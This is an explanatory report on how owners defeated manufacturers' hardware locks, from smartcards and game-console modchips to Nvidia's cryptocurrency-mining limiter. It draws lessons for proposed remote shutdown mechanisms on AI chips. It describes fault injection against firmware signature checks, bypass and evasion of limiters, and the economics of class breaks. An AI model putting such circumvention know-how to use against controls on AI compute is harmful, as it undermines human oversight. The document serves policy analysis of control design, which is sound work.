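# How owners defeated manufacturers' hardware locks, and what this implies for shutdown mechanisms in AI chips

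## What a hardware lock is and how to measure its resistance

A hardware lock is a restriction that a manufacturer builds into a machine's chips or built-in software and does not intend the owner to remove. Game consoles block copied games, tractors keep their owners out of repair functions, and diesel trucks cut their engine power when the emissions system reports a fault. In 2021 the chip maker Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed down when they mined cryptocurrency. Researchers have proposed locks that would let an outside party stop an AI chip from running. The operator of a locked machine owns or runs it and has physical access to it. The controller, which may be a manufacturer, a regulator or a licensing body, decides when the lock lets the machine work.

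A hardware lock is difficult to make secure because the person it restrains has the machine in their hands. They can open the case, measure the signals inside, try again after every failure and buy a second machine if the first one dies. The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson remarked that designers turn to tamper resistance where the two sides mistrust each other, and that this makes the subject hard. A phone's SIM card contains a secret key that identifies the customer to the network, and the customer has no real motive to break into it. Anderson thought pay television was a more serious case, because a subscriber who defeats the card in the decoder can watch without paying.

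### The parts of a lock

A hardware lock has three parts. The first is a check for some condition, such as a paid-up subscription, an original disc or a full tank of exhaust fluid. The second is something the operator cannot produce, usually a secret key or a cryptographic signature. The third is a component that slows the machine down or keeps it from starting when the check fails. The operator needs to defeat only one of these. Strong cryptography protects only the second, so the operator can still feed the check a false reading or bypass the limiting component.

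Many modern locks depend on signed firmware, which is built-in software that the machine runs only if it carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. The manufacturer creates the signature with a private key that stays on its premises. The machine contains the matching public key, which can only verify signatures, so an owner who reads it out still can't sign modified firmware. The boot ROM, the first code a chip runs when it powers on, makes the first check. Because this code is fixed in the silicon, operators can't overwrite it, but the manufacturer also can't correct mistakes in chips it has already sold.

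PSA Certified (2024), a certification scheme for chips in connected devices, lists three ways such a start-up check fails: the chip performs no check, the check contains an error, or an attacker disturbs the chip during the check. Attackers can also exploit updates, for example by getting around the rule against installing older firmware. An older version still has a valid signature and may contain a vulnerability that the manufacturer has since fixed.

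Disturbing the chip is called fault injection. Anderson and Kuhn (1996) explained in *Tamper Resistance* why it works. Signals take time to pass through each transistor, and each storage element in a processor reads its input during a window of a few picoseconds. A very short disturbance of the supply voltage or the clock therefore affects only some transistors, and the processor carries out a wrong instruction. If that instruction was meant to check a password or signature, a single error can defeat the protection, even though the mathematics of the signature remains sound. The attacker does not know in advance what each disturbance will do, but can search systematically for one that works as long as the chip behaves the same way after every restart.

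### How a lock ends

A bypass makes the lock stop working. Early pay-television cards came with all channels enabled, and the broadcaster then sent signals to switch off any the subscriber had not paid for. To record these signals, the card needed a higher voltage, which it received through a separate contact. Anderson and Kuhn report that subscribers covered that contact with tape, cancelled their subscriptions and kept watching.

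Evasion leaves the lock working while the operator does what they want in a way it does not detect. For example, a tablet with a one-hour limit on a game app keeps enforcing the limit while a child plays the same game in the browser. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a rating guide from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, likewise separates attackers who disconnect a chip's sensor from those who find gaps in what the sensor monitors. A tougher casing helps against disconnection but not against a gap in coverage, which the designer has to close by changing the condition that the lock checks.

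Withdrawal happens when a lock's controller, a court or a legislature ends its use, and it doesn't require an attacker. One family of smartcards had a circuit that raised an alarm when the clock ran too slowly, because a slow clock lets an attacker step through the program one instruction at a time. But the clock also fluctuates whenever a card powers up. Anderson and Kuhn report that this caused so many false alarms that the card's operating system stopped using the circuit. The circuit still worked, but attackers could then step through the programs without setting off an alarm.

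Defeats differ in how far they spread as well as in how they work. Schneier's short essay *Class Breaks* (January 2017) contrasts two kinds of door lock. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock does not guarantee success with the next of the same design, so this is a per-unit defeat. With an electronic hotel lock, an attacker may find a design flaw and make a key card that opens every door. Once the attacker publishes the software, people with no skill can do the same. Schneier calls this a class break, meaning a defeat that, once found, works on every machine of the type with little further effort.

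A real case came seven years later. According to ASIS International's *Security Vulnerability Allows Intruders to Unlock Hotel Rooms Using Forged Keycards*, researchers showed that one pair of forged cards could open every room in a hotel that used Saflok locks. There were over three million of these locks in 131 countries. Many defeats fall between the two extremes. For example, the modchips that console owners soldered into their machines came from a single design, but each console needed its own chip and someone to solder it in.

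### Three measures of how long and how widely

Three measures let us compare locks as different as a graphics card's and a truck's. The first is the time from first sale to the first public defeat. The second is the time until an owner with no special skill can buy or download that defeat. The third is the share of machines affected.

All of these measures can mislead. Someone may have defeated a lock long before the first public defeat. In RFID Journal's *Hackers Show Vulnerabilities of RFID-Based Hotel Door Locks*, Lennert Wouters, one of the researchers behind the Saflok work, said that the flaw had probably been there for a long time and that his team was unlikely to be the first to find it. The publication date therefore sets only an upper limit on how long a lock held, and the true figure may be much lower. A weak lock can also survive for decades if nobody wants to break it, as the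 SIM card suggests, so a long life is evidence of strength only if capable people were trying to break the lock.

After a lock is first publicly defeated, how soon ordinary owners can obtain the method depends on how much skill it requires and whether anyone finds it worthwhile to package. A class break in software can reach them within a day.

The share of machines affected can mean the share on which a defeat would work or the share on which somebody has used it. The defeat of the Saflok hotel locks would have worked on three million of them, but the manufacturer, Dormakaba, knew of no case in which anyone had used it. The number of vulnerable machines also falls as the controller repairs them. TechRadar's *This security flaw could let hackers unlock hotel doors across the world* dates the discovery of the Saflok flaw to 2022 and reports that the hardware replacement was slow and still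 unfinished when the researchers published their findings in 2024.

### Classes of attacker

Anderson and Kuhn divide attackers into three classes, using a scheme from engineers at IBM. Class I attackers are clever outsiders with limited knowledge of the system and moderately sophisticated equipment, who look for weaknesses that already exist. Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders with specialised training, good instruments and potential access to most of the system. Class III attackers are funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists and use the most advanced analysis tools.

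A product's reputation was a poor guide to which class of attacker it would stop. A European signals security agency had described one series of microcontrollers from Dallas Semiconductor as the most secure processors on general sale. The model that Kuhn attacked encrypted everything it kept in external memory with a key unique to each device, which an alarm could erase. Without trying to extract the key, Kuhn fed the processor more than 300 guesses a second at encrypted instructions and watched for recognisable behaviour. Because the chip encrypted its data only eight bits at a time, there were few enough guesses to work through, and he eventually had the chip output its own memory. The attack took him less than three months in a student laboratory, with an ordinary computer and about $300 of additional parts. In IBM's classification, he was a clever outsider. The designers had guarded against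 someone cutting into the chip, but had apparently not considered someone who only sent it inputs and observed its behaviour.

Funded organisations are harder to keep out. A senior official at a government agency, after reading a draft of the paper, told Anderson and Kuhn that nobody can keep the contents of a chip from a capable, motivated opponent, and that "at most one can impose cost and delay". The official is unnamed and was talking about the chips of the 1990s, and designers have added many defences since. The remark also concerns only the extraction of secrets, which is just one way to defeat a lock. Even today, though, certification methods grade products by the strength of the attacker they resist, and no grade means that a product is unbreakable.

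Anderson and Kuhn cared most about whether an opponent can get at the device unsupervised. Banks used a security module from Visa, in effect a safe with a small computer inside. Opening the lid cut the power to the module's memory, which erased the keys. A service engineer could have disabled the lid switch on one visit and taken the keys on the next. The banks did not mind because they kept the module under observation and controlled the visits, but nobody observes the owner of a game console.

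The Visa module is tamper-resistant, meaning that its construction makes interference difficult. A device is tamper-evident if interference leaves a trace that an inspector can find. Anderson and Kuhn's example of a package that can resist a funded organisation while unsupervised is the seismic sensors that verify nuclear test bans. These sensors rely heavily on detection. Engineers put them in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete, so the sensors are likely to register any attempt to dig them out. Random inspections add further protection. The arrangement assumes that inspectors can reach the site and that the host country will face consequences if they find signs of interference.

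### Rating an attack

The cost and delay of an attack can be roughly quantified. Common Criteria (2022), the international standard by which laboratories certify the security of IT products, has evaluators add up points for the elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product's design, access to the product and equipment that an attack requires. The standard describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators adjust them to the technology. It gives no points for motivation, which it treats as hard to quantify, but notes that a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the necessary expertise and resources.

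Chips have their own table in the European Union's certification scheme, which Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro (2026) identify as the first cybersecurity scheme the Union adopted. The catalogue entry from the EU agency ENISA, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists version 2 of the table, dated December 2025, as the applicable version. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from an industry body for secure chips, gives the same point ranges.

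Evaluators using this table score every attack in two stages. The first, identification, covers the work of finding the attack and demonstrating it once. The second, exploitation, covers the work a different person must do to repeat it on another device from written instructions.

In an invented example, a vending machine runs only signed firmware. An expert works from public documents for six weeks, uses up four machines and needs a high-end oscilloscope to find a voltage disturbance that makes the chip skip the signature check. Someone with basic training then repeats the attack in an afternoon, with equipment costing less than €10,000.

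| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than one month | 5 | Less than one day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Access | Fewer than 10 samples | 0 | Fewer than 10 samples | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Standard | 2 |
| Special test samples | Not required | 0 | Not applicable | – |
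| Total | | 13 | | 7 |

The sum is 20. Totals up to 15 receive no rating, 16 to 20 are rated Basic, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. The vending machine therefore resists attackers with Basic potential but not stronger ones.

Now suppose the expert spends another month building a small circuit board that any owner can fit in half an hour. The extra month adds no points, because the expert's time was already in the band above one month. Repeating the attack no longer takes training or an afternoon, so it scores only the 2 points for standard equipment. The total drops to 15 and the product loses its rating, although nobody has altered the machine. If the expert had instead extracted a master key common to all the machines, ENISA's rules would generally allow no points for repetition, and the total would be 13.

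*Assessing Security Levels Functional Interoperability* (Mao, 2025) gives a real laboratory's worked example, which scored higher. It rates a voltage disturbance against a firmware signature check at 28 points, or Moderate, with 14 for finding the attack and 14 for repeating it. The paper uses a related table for hardware devices with security boxes, so the totals are not strictly comparable. But half of the points are for repeating the attack, which makes this example much closer to a per-unit defeat than the vending machine's circuit board.

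For mass-produced machines, the separate scores for discovering an attack and repeating it are more informative than their total. An attack that scores 31 for discovery and zero for repetition is rated High, the best grade in the table, but after the first success it can open every machine of the same type.

### When defeat pays

Point tables also leave out what the attacker stands to gain. A simple condition brings it in. The condition is this report's own and comes from no published source. Defeating a lock pays when

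N × v × T > D + N × (c + p × F)

Here N is the number of machines, v the gain per machine per day, T the number of days of use after the defeat, D the cost of developing the defeat, c the cost of applying it to each machine, p the chance of a penalty per machine and F the size of that penalty.

Suppose an unlocked machine earns $2 a day more than a locked one and has 500 days of use ahead of it. Developing a way to defeat the lock costs $50,000, and applying it costs $100 per machine. The owner also runs a 1 per cent risk of a $10,000 penalty, which adds an expected cost of $100. A single owner would spend $50,200 to gain $1,000, and so would leave the lock alone. If owners share the development cost, each is $800 better off before paying a share of it, so 63 owners are enough to cover the $50,000. With 1,000 owners, each share is $50, and each owner spends $250 to gain $1,000. An operator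 with 1,000 machines gets the same result alone and has no need to publish or sell the method, so the defeat might never show up in the two measures of time.

Some of the costs on the right-hand side protect the lock better than others. If the controller makes the defeat ten times as hard to develop, at $500,000, the threshold rises to just over 625 machines, which a popular product or a large fleet would still exceed. If the controller raises c, the cost of applying the defeat to each machine, from $100 to $900, the expected gain disappears, so the defeat isn't worthwhile for any number of machines. A 9 per cent chance of the penalty would have the same effect. The difference between a class break and a per-unit defeat therefore matters a great deal, because a class break pushes c towards zero.

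The controller can also shorten T. ENISA gives the example of a smartcard whose individual keys the system deactivates within days of a reported loss, which makes an attack that takes a week useless. If the card holds keys that the whole system shares, an attack that takes a year can be worthwhile. A flaw in a boot ROM is the worst case for the controller because T then lasts for the rest of the machine's life.

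Two of the quantities are hard to estimate in practice. Development may cost the owners nothing because a student or hobbyist does the work out of curiosity and gives it away, in which case the number of machines no longer affects the calculation. The quantity v is a sum of money for operators who want money, but for a government or a determined individual it is whatever they would be willing to pay, which a controller can seldom find out beforehand.

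## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, 2021 to 2022

Until September 2022, anyone with a suitable graphics card could earn Ethereum, the largest cryptocurrency after Bitcoin, by mining it. Mining computers competed to solve a numerical puzzle by trial and error, and the network paid the winners in new coins. A miner's income depended on the hash rate, the number of guesses the machine made per second. A good graphics card made tens of millions, so miners measured the rate in megahashes (millions of guesses) per second, or MH/s. In early 2021 the price of Ethereum was climbing, chips were scarce, and miners were buying up cards that Nvidia had designed for video games.

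Nvidia published its response a week before it launched a new mid-range card, the RTX 3060, on 25 February 2021. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the card would mine Ethereum at about half its unrestricted speed. Miners could instead buy a new line of cards without display outputs, called Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMPs), which would leave the GeForce line to gamers.

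Nvidia also had commercial reasons for the limit. Smith (2021) noted in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070* that the mining cards fetched higher prices. And when the boom ended, gaming cards that miners had bought would return to the second-hand market and compete with Nvidia's new ones, as they had in 2018. The limit had to last only as long as the boom to serve either purpose.

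### What the limiter checked

Nvidia put the check in the driver, the software that a computer's operating system uses to control the card. According to Wuebbling, the driver detected "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and then cut the hash rate. Nvidia gave few other details, but Smith thought the detection was fairly easy. The speed of Ethereum mining depends on how fast the card can read its memory, and the reads are almost entirely from random locations. Games and most other calculations do not use memory this way. Smith had never seen the limiter slow down anything other than Ethereum mining on an RTX 3060.

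The driver also checked how the card was installed, including the width of its connection to the motherboard. A gaming computer usually has one card on a wide connection, while a mining rig often runs many cards on narrow ones.

*Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*, published by Tom's Hardware, quotes Nvidia's head of communications, Bryan Del Rizzo. He said that owners could not get around the limiter by editing the check out of the driver, because a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware protected it. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that this protection relied on signed firmware and signed drivers. But a signature proves only who issued a driver, so a signed driver could still lack the limiter.

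### The driver that Nvidia released by mistake

In the second week of March 2021, Nvidia gave developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme a trial driver, version 470.05, with an incomplete limiter. The German sites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase installed the driver and found that their RTX 3060 cards mined Ethereum at full speed. Smith reported this on 16 March, 19 days after the card went on sale. Nvidia confirmed that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

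By then other websites were hosting copies. The driver had no expiry date, and the cards accepted it because Nvidia's signature on it was genuine. Nvidia had claimed that owners would not be able to restore full speed by installing an older driver, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*. This was true at launch, when every driver for the card contained the limiter. Driver 470.05 lacked it, and Nvidia could not make the cards it had already sold reject that driver.

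This was a bypass, because the limiter no longer acted on the mining software, and it took no skill from the owner. Tom's Hardware mentioned that some miners seemed to need modified firmware as well, but it needed none in its own tests, and XDA Developers also reported that the driver was enough. The bypass was limited because the driver ran on Windows, whereas industrial miners preferred Linux, and because the check on the connection to the motherboard still worked. Owners of early RTX 3060 cards also used dummy plugs, according to *New NBMiner Update Reportedly Enables Better Mining Performance For LHR-limited NVIDIA Cards*. A dummy plug makes a card behave as if it had a monitor attached, like a card in a gaming computer. This was a minor case of evasion, because the check still ran but received a false reading.

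Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limit made a profit of around $5 a day. The driver was free, and nobody faced a penalty for installing it, so even an owner with a single card had good reason to use it.

### The revised limiter

In May 2021 Nvidia started shipping RTX 3060 cards with new firmware and extended the limit to three faster models, the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti. The new firmware did not work with older drivers that lacked the limiter, so miners could no longer use driver 470.05 to bypass it. Because the three faster models had first gone on sale without a limit, Nvidia labelled the new versions "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. The name soon came to cover every version of the limiter, and miners called the original one on the RTX 3060 LHRv1 and the revision LHRv2.

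The revision applied only to cards Nvidia had yet to make. Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, said it would not affect cards already purchased. Nvidia also left out the RTX 3090, its most expensive gaming card, which at $1,500 took longer to earn back its price and so appealed less to miners. Even so, cards with the limit (LHR models) soon made up over 80 per cent of shipments of the current GeForce generation, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*, published that August.

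### Mining just below the threshold

The first public progress against the revised limiter came on 15 August 2021, less than three months after the faster LHR cards began to ship. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported that a new version of NBMiner, a popular mining program, raised the hash rate from 50 per cent of full speed to between 68 and 70 per cent. Liu estimated in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter, Restores 70% Performance* that an RTX 3060 Ti, which could do 60 MH/s without a limit and about 30 with one, now reached up to 41. The program worked on Linux and Windows, and with Nvidia's latest drivers.

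NBMiner left the limiter active and kept just below the point at which it would respond. According to the hardware site KitGuru, users set the share of the full hash rate to aim for, and the developer recommended 68 per cent. The release notes for a rival program, trexminer's *T-Rex 0.25.15*, say that it found the right level by raising its speed in small steps and slowing down once the limiter began to trigger too often. Neither signatures nor the handshake could prevent this kind of evasion, because the mining programs did not change the driver or the firmware.

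T-Rex added another way to evade the limit in version 0.24.0, which the mining pool 2Miners dates to 7 October 2021. The program used the card's full capacity by mining two currencies at once. Liu reported in *Cryptominers Bypass Nvidia LHR Limiters By Mining Two Coins at Once* that up to 30 per cent of that capacity went to Ethereum and 70 per cent to a less profitable coin, such as Ergo or Ravencoin. Mining two coins required more than 8 gigabytes of memory, which ruled out the RTX 3060 Ti and the RTX 3070.

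Miners could also switch from Ethereum to another currency. PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs*, which drew on interviews by PCMag, reports that a miner identified only as Sev did this with his LHR cards. The limiter did not affect most other currencies, but it probably reacted to at least one algorithm similar to Ethereum's, since T-Rex's notes also include an unlock for Ergo.

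Progress on Ethereum itself was slow over the winter. By January 2022, a miner with nearly 30 limited RTX 3060 cards had told PCMag that they ran at 70 to 74 per cent of their full mining speed. Wccftech reports 70 to 80 per cent for the months before the full unlock.

### The Lapsus$ theft and the false unlockers

In February 2022 a tool called "Nvidia RTX LHR v2 Unlocker" appeared online. Its supposed developer promised to restore full mining speed by modifying the card's firmware. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Utility promising to restore mining performance on Nvidia GPUs actually malware* (2022) reports that Tom's Hardware and PC Gamer both publicised the tool and had to warn readers against it a day later. The installer left the limiter intact and infected the user's computer. Datto's *What is Nvidia RTX-LHR v2 Unlocker and How Does it Work?* found that the attackers had assembled it from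 malicious tools that were easy to obtain. Miners had no simple way to tell a real unlocker from a fake one, so trying any of them risked an infection.

Within days, a criminal group called Lapsus$ made a more serious threat. It claimed to have stolen more than a terabyte of data from Nvidia, including circuit schematics and the source code of drivers and firmware. In a message partly reproduced in Sophos' *Ransomware with a difference*, it threatened to publish a folder of hardware files unless Nvidia removed the limit from all RTX 30-series cards. On 1 March the group changed its terms and demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hacker Seeks $1 Million for LHR Ethereum Bypass* reports that the group also offered to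 sell a bypass for the limit for $1 million.

Lapsus$ probably did not have a working bypass. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hackers Threaten to Release Mining-Limiter Killer* asked why a group that already had one would need Nvidia to lift the limit. The police then arrested several suspected members, most of them apparently teenagers. In May, PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked for the RTX 3080* concluded that the group had apparently never published a bypass.

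The stolen files could still have helped someone else, because the source code would have revealed the secret attributes that Nvidia's driver looked for. No published evidence connects the stolen data to the first full unlock, which came about ten weeks after the theft. The timing suggests a link, but mining programs had already reached 70 per cent of full speed six months before the theft.

### The full unlocks of May 2022

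On 7 May 2022 NiceHash, which runs a mining marketplace and makes mining software, announced that its QuickMiner program fully unlocked LHR cards. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) covered the announcement the next day. Independent tests confirmed the claim. PC Gamer reported that the Polish site Benchmark.pl measured 117 MH/s on an RTX 3080 Ti that had previously reached 85 to 88. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, Liu tested another RTX 3080 Ti, which rose from 77 MH/s to between 108 and 110 at a moderate setting. The revised limiter had prevented full-speed Ethereum mining for just over eleven months.

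NiceHash did not explain how the unlock worked, presumably so that Nvidia could not easily fix it, as Mann suggested in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*. The unlock is therefore hard to classify. It was probably a bypass, because a program running at full speed cannot stay below the limiter's threshold. But the software might instead have disguised its memory use so well that the driver no longer detected the mining, which would be evasion.

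Like other class breaks, the unlock spread quickly. Mann noted that a competitor, Kryptex, announced a similar unlock almost immediately. *Lhr unlock miners*, a thread on a miners' forum, lists four more programs that had full unlocks within "a couple of days". It is not known whether their developers found the method independently or copied it. None of them charged separately for the unlock. Mining programs usually keep a small share of what they mine, around 1 per cent according to the thread. On a card that earned $3.50 a day, this came to three or four cents, but 100,000 such cards would bring in about $3,500 a day. The developers could thus recover the cost of the work without selling the unlock, and owners could adopt it at almost no expense.

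Miners still could not fully unlock two models launched in early 2022, the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte version of the RTX 3080, which had a third version of the limiter, LHRv3. Liu's RTX 3080 stayed at about 65 MH/s with the new software. NiceHash then released an update that raised both models to 90 per cent of full speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. A reader commented below the article that NBMiner had done the same more than a week earlier. By 19 May, miners had partly or fully circumvented all three versions, according to Harmer (2022), *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*. The programs may have fallen 10 per cent short of full speed because they were still avoiding a working limiter, but no source confirms or rules this out.

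Nvidia could have tightened the limiter in a new driver, but Liu pointed out that owners of the older LHR cards could keep the driver they had. The revised firmware set a minimum driver version but could not force anyone to install a later one.

### How much mining the limiter prevented

Suppose a miner bought an LHR card on 1 June 2021, ran it continuously until Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022, and installed each improvement on the day it came out.

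| Period | Days | Speed | Full-speed days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June to 15 August 2021 | 75 | 50% | 37.5 |
| 15 August 2021 to 7 May 2022 | 265 | 70% | 79.5 |
| 7 May to 15 September 2022 | 131 | 100% | 0 |
| Total | 471 | | 117 |

The limiter prevented 117 ÷ 471, or about 25 per cent, of the Ethereum mining that the card could have done. The result does not depend much on the intermediate steps. If the card had reached 80 per cent, the top of Wccftech's range, at the start of 2022, the loss would fall to 22 per cent. A miner who never updated the software would have lost half.

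The version of the limiter matters much more. An RTX 3060 bought on the first day of sale, in a Windows computer that passed the remaining checks, could mine at full speed from 16 March 2021. It lost the equivalent of 9.5 days of full-speed mining out of 567, less than 2 per cent. A card with LHRv3, bought on 1 February 2022 and 90 per cent unlocked from 19 May, lost about 29 per cent of its potential mining over a shorter mining life.

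The limiter may have reduced income by a larger share than it reduced mining output, because the last 131 days in the table, when the card ran at full speed, fell in a period of poor earnings. If those days had brought in nothing and earnings had been steady before then, the share of income lost would be 117 ÷ 340, or 34 per cent. However, miners could switch to a coin that the limiter did not affect, so they could lose at most the difference in earnings between Ethereum and the next best option. A miner like Sev, who preferred another coin anyway, would have lost almost nothing.

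### Whether gamers benefited

Nobody appears to have published a good study of whether the limiter lowered prices or left more cards for gamers. The available evidence consists of interviews, sales figures and general price trends. From May 2021, shops had old and new versions of the same models that differed only in the limit, and the gap between their prices would have shown how much extra miners would pay to avoid it.

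The miners who spoke to PCMag dismissed the limiter. One of them, Blake Teeter, called it pointless. He had about 95 cards, around 20 of them limited, and earned $4,500 a month from Ethereum after paying for electricity. In *NVIDIA’s GPU Hash Rate Limiter Deemed Pointless By Cryptocurrency Miners*, Butts also cites NiceHash's estimate that a limited RTX 3080 could still make about $125 a month in December 2021. NiceHash claimed that the limit "did not discourage miners at all", but it made its money from miners. The interviews also left out anyone the limiter had deterred.

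However, remarks by two of the miners suggest that buyers preferred unlimited cards while they could get them. Sev said that he bought limited cards because resellers had bought up the unlimited ones. Tim Tarshis, who owned the RTX 3060 cards that ran at 70 to 74 per cent, chose them because more were available. The limit made a card less attractive, but miners would still buy it in a shortage.

Nvidia told investors in its *NVDA Q2 2022 Earnings Call* that mining's contribution to its gaming revenue was "difficult to quantify". Miners were buying LHR cards too, so the high share of these cards in shipments does not show that most went to gamers, although TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* took it as a sign that they had.

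Sales of the dedicated mining cards are somewhat more informative, because the limiter was supposed to steer miners towards them. Sales were $266 million in the quarter that Nvidia reported in August 2021, against a forecast of $400 million, and fell to $24 million within two more quarters. HotHardware's *That Sketchy NVIDIA RTX LHR Unlocker Tool* cites the low figure as a sign that the limiter did little to deter miners.

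The mining cards were also poor value. The fastest model that Nvidia first announced, the 90HX, did 86 MH/s on 320 watts, while an RTX 3080 without the limit did 98 MH/s on 224 watts, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*. If a limited RTX 3080 also drew 224 watts, it would mine less per watt than the 90HX at half speed, but more at 70 per cent. NBMiner's partial evasion therefore removed much of the reason to buy a mining card.

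Graphics card prices fell, but the timing makes the limiter an unlikely cause. The Block described a steady decline from at least the start of 2022, when limited cards were already running at 70 per cent or more of their full mining speed, and the full unlock in May did not cause another shortage. The fall in Ethereum's price over the same months is the likelier explanation. In August NVIDIA (2022) reported that its gaming revenue had fallen by 44 per cent in one quarter.

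### A lock that had to outlast a boom

The limiter arguably still succeeded in part. Ethereum's plan to abandon mining was well known, and when NBMiner reached 70 per cent of full speed in August 2021, Liu expected the change at the end of that year or early in 2022. If the change had come on time, mining would have ended before anyone restored full speed on cards with the revised limiter. It came late, which gave NiceHash time to do so.

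Even so, the full unlock came too late to make new cards worth buying. Liu calculated in May 2022 that an RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day and would take nearly a year to pay for itself. Ethereum mining ended 131 days later, enough time to earn about $460 at that rate. Installing the unlock made sense for someone who already owned the card, since it added roughly a dollar a day and cost almost nothing. But Nvidia had wanted to influence who bought the cards, and by then miners had little reason to buy them.

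A weakness of the argument is that the boom ended for reasons unrelated to the limiter. In the months when mining was most profitable, limited cards already ran at 70 per cent or more of their full mining speed, and the miners whom PCMag interviewed were buying them. Without better data, it is hard to claim more than Shilov's judgement, in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, that the limiter "somewhat limited the appeal" of the cards.

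Nvidia eventually removed the limiter itself. On 13 October 2022, four weeks after Ethereum stopped mining, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the latest Windows driver, 522.25, no longer applied it. The owner of an RTX 3080 Ti had noticed the card running at 112 MH/s with ordinary mining software. The release notes did not mention the change. Shilov reported that the new Linux driver, 520.56.06, had also dropped the limiter. TechPowerUp saw the removal as an attempt to clear unsold stock. Nvidia also had no obvious reason to maintain a limit on a kind of mining that no longer existed. Tom's Hardware has since reported that Nvidia's RTX 5090D, a card made for the Chinese market, has limiters on both cryptocurrency mining and AI work.

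## Game consoles, modchips and the lock that held for twelve years

The lock on a game console has to last for as long as people buy games for the machine, which can be seven years or more, whereas Nvidia's limiter had to last only until Ethereum mining ended. Console makers often sell the hardware at or below cost and earn their profit on the games. In slides for a talk at the cryptographic hardware conference CHES (2002), the engineer Andrew Huang put the loss on each console at $100 to $200, which took the maker about 20 games to recover. When Microsoft launched the first Xbox, it wanted to prevent game copying and online cheating, and to keep people from buying the subsidised console as a cheap computer.

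### What a modchip does

Sony launched the first PlayStation in Japan in December 1994, according to Copetti, a site about console hardware. The games came on CDs, which owners could copy once CD writers became affordable. Sony therefore pressed a slight wobble into the track of every disc. The wobble encodes four letters, which ConsoleMods gives as SCEI for Japan, SCEA for North America and SCEE for Europe. A home CD writer copied the game but not the wobble. The console did not run a disc if the letters were missing or belonged to another region.

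A modchip is a small chip that someone solders to a console's circuit board to get past such a check. In the PlayStation, it sent the expected letters whatever disc was in the drive. This was evasion, like the dummy plugs that miners fitted to their graphics cards. Hackaday's *How the Sony PlayStation Was Hacked* (2018) traces the first chips to players who wanted games from Japan. But Sony used one signal for both the region check and the copy protection, so the same chip also let them play copied games.

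Sony relied on the difficulty of manufacturing a disc that contained the four letters, not on keeping the letters secret. The modchip made such a disc unnecessary. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024) criticizes papers on detecting tampered circuit boards for often citing modchips as their motivation but rarely discussing security architecture. The PlayStation supports this criticism, since its designers trusted a signal that anyone could imitate by soldering a chip into the console.

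### How a per-unit defeat became common

Each modchip defeated the lock on only one console, but the cost per console was low because the chips were cheap microcontrollers, hobbyists shared the program that ran on them, and fitting one took skill but no special equipment.

Copying also had to become cheap. One reader of Hackaday's article remembered blank CDs costing about £30 each when a two-disc game sold for £25, so copying the game cost more than twice as much as buying it. This reader got the blanks from work. Another reader paid about £700 for a CD writer and later bought blanks at three for £10. At that price, the savings on a few games could cover the cost of a chip, and he fitted so many chips that he lost count.

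Eddy Stevens sold copied PlayStation games and, on three dates in 2001, sold and installed modchips, according to the High Court of Australia's judgment in *Stevens v Kabushiki Kaisha Sony Computer Entertainment* (2005). Dealers like him turned a job for hobbyists into a service any owner could buy.

Sony responded by making some later games check whether the console was still receiving the letters at a moment when no genuine disc would supply them. If it was, the game stopped. The check also blocked genuine discs played in a modified console. Modchip makers then produced "stealth" chips that switched themselves off after start-up. According to Hackaday, these undetectable chips ended the contest, but they came so late in the console's life that only dedicated players fitted them. Nobody has a reliable count of modified PlayStations.

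### Seven consoles compared

Much of the record of how long console locks held comes from the people who defeated them. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), a talk the hacker group fail0verflow gave that December at the Chaos Communication Congress in Germany, included a table of times to defeat that guest speaker Michael Steil had first compiled in 2007. The table gives one month for Nintendo's Wii, two months for Sony's portable PSP, four for the first Xbox, and twelve each for Nintendo's GameCube and Microsoft's Xbox 360. Apple's iPhone took 11 days and its iPad one day, while Sony's PlayStation 3 took four years.

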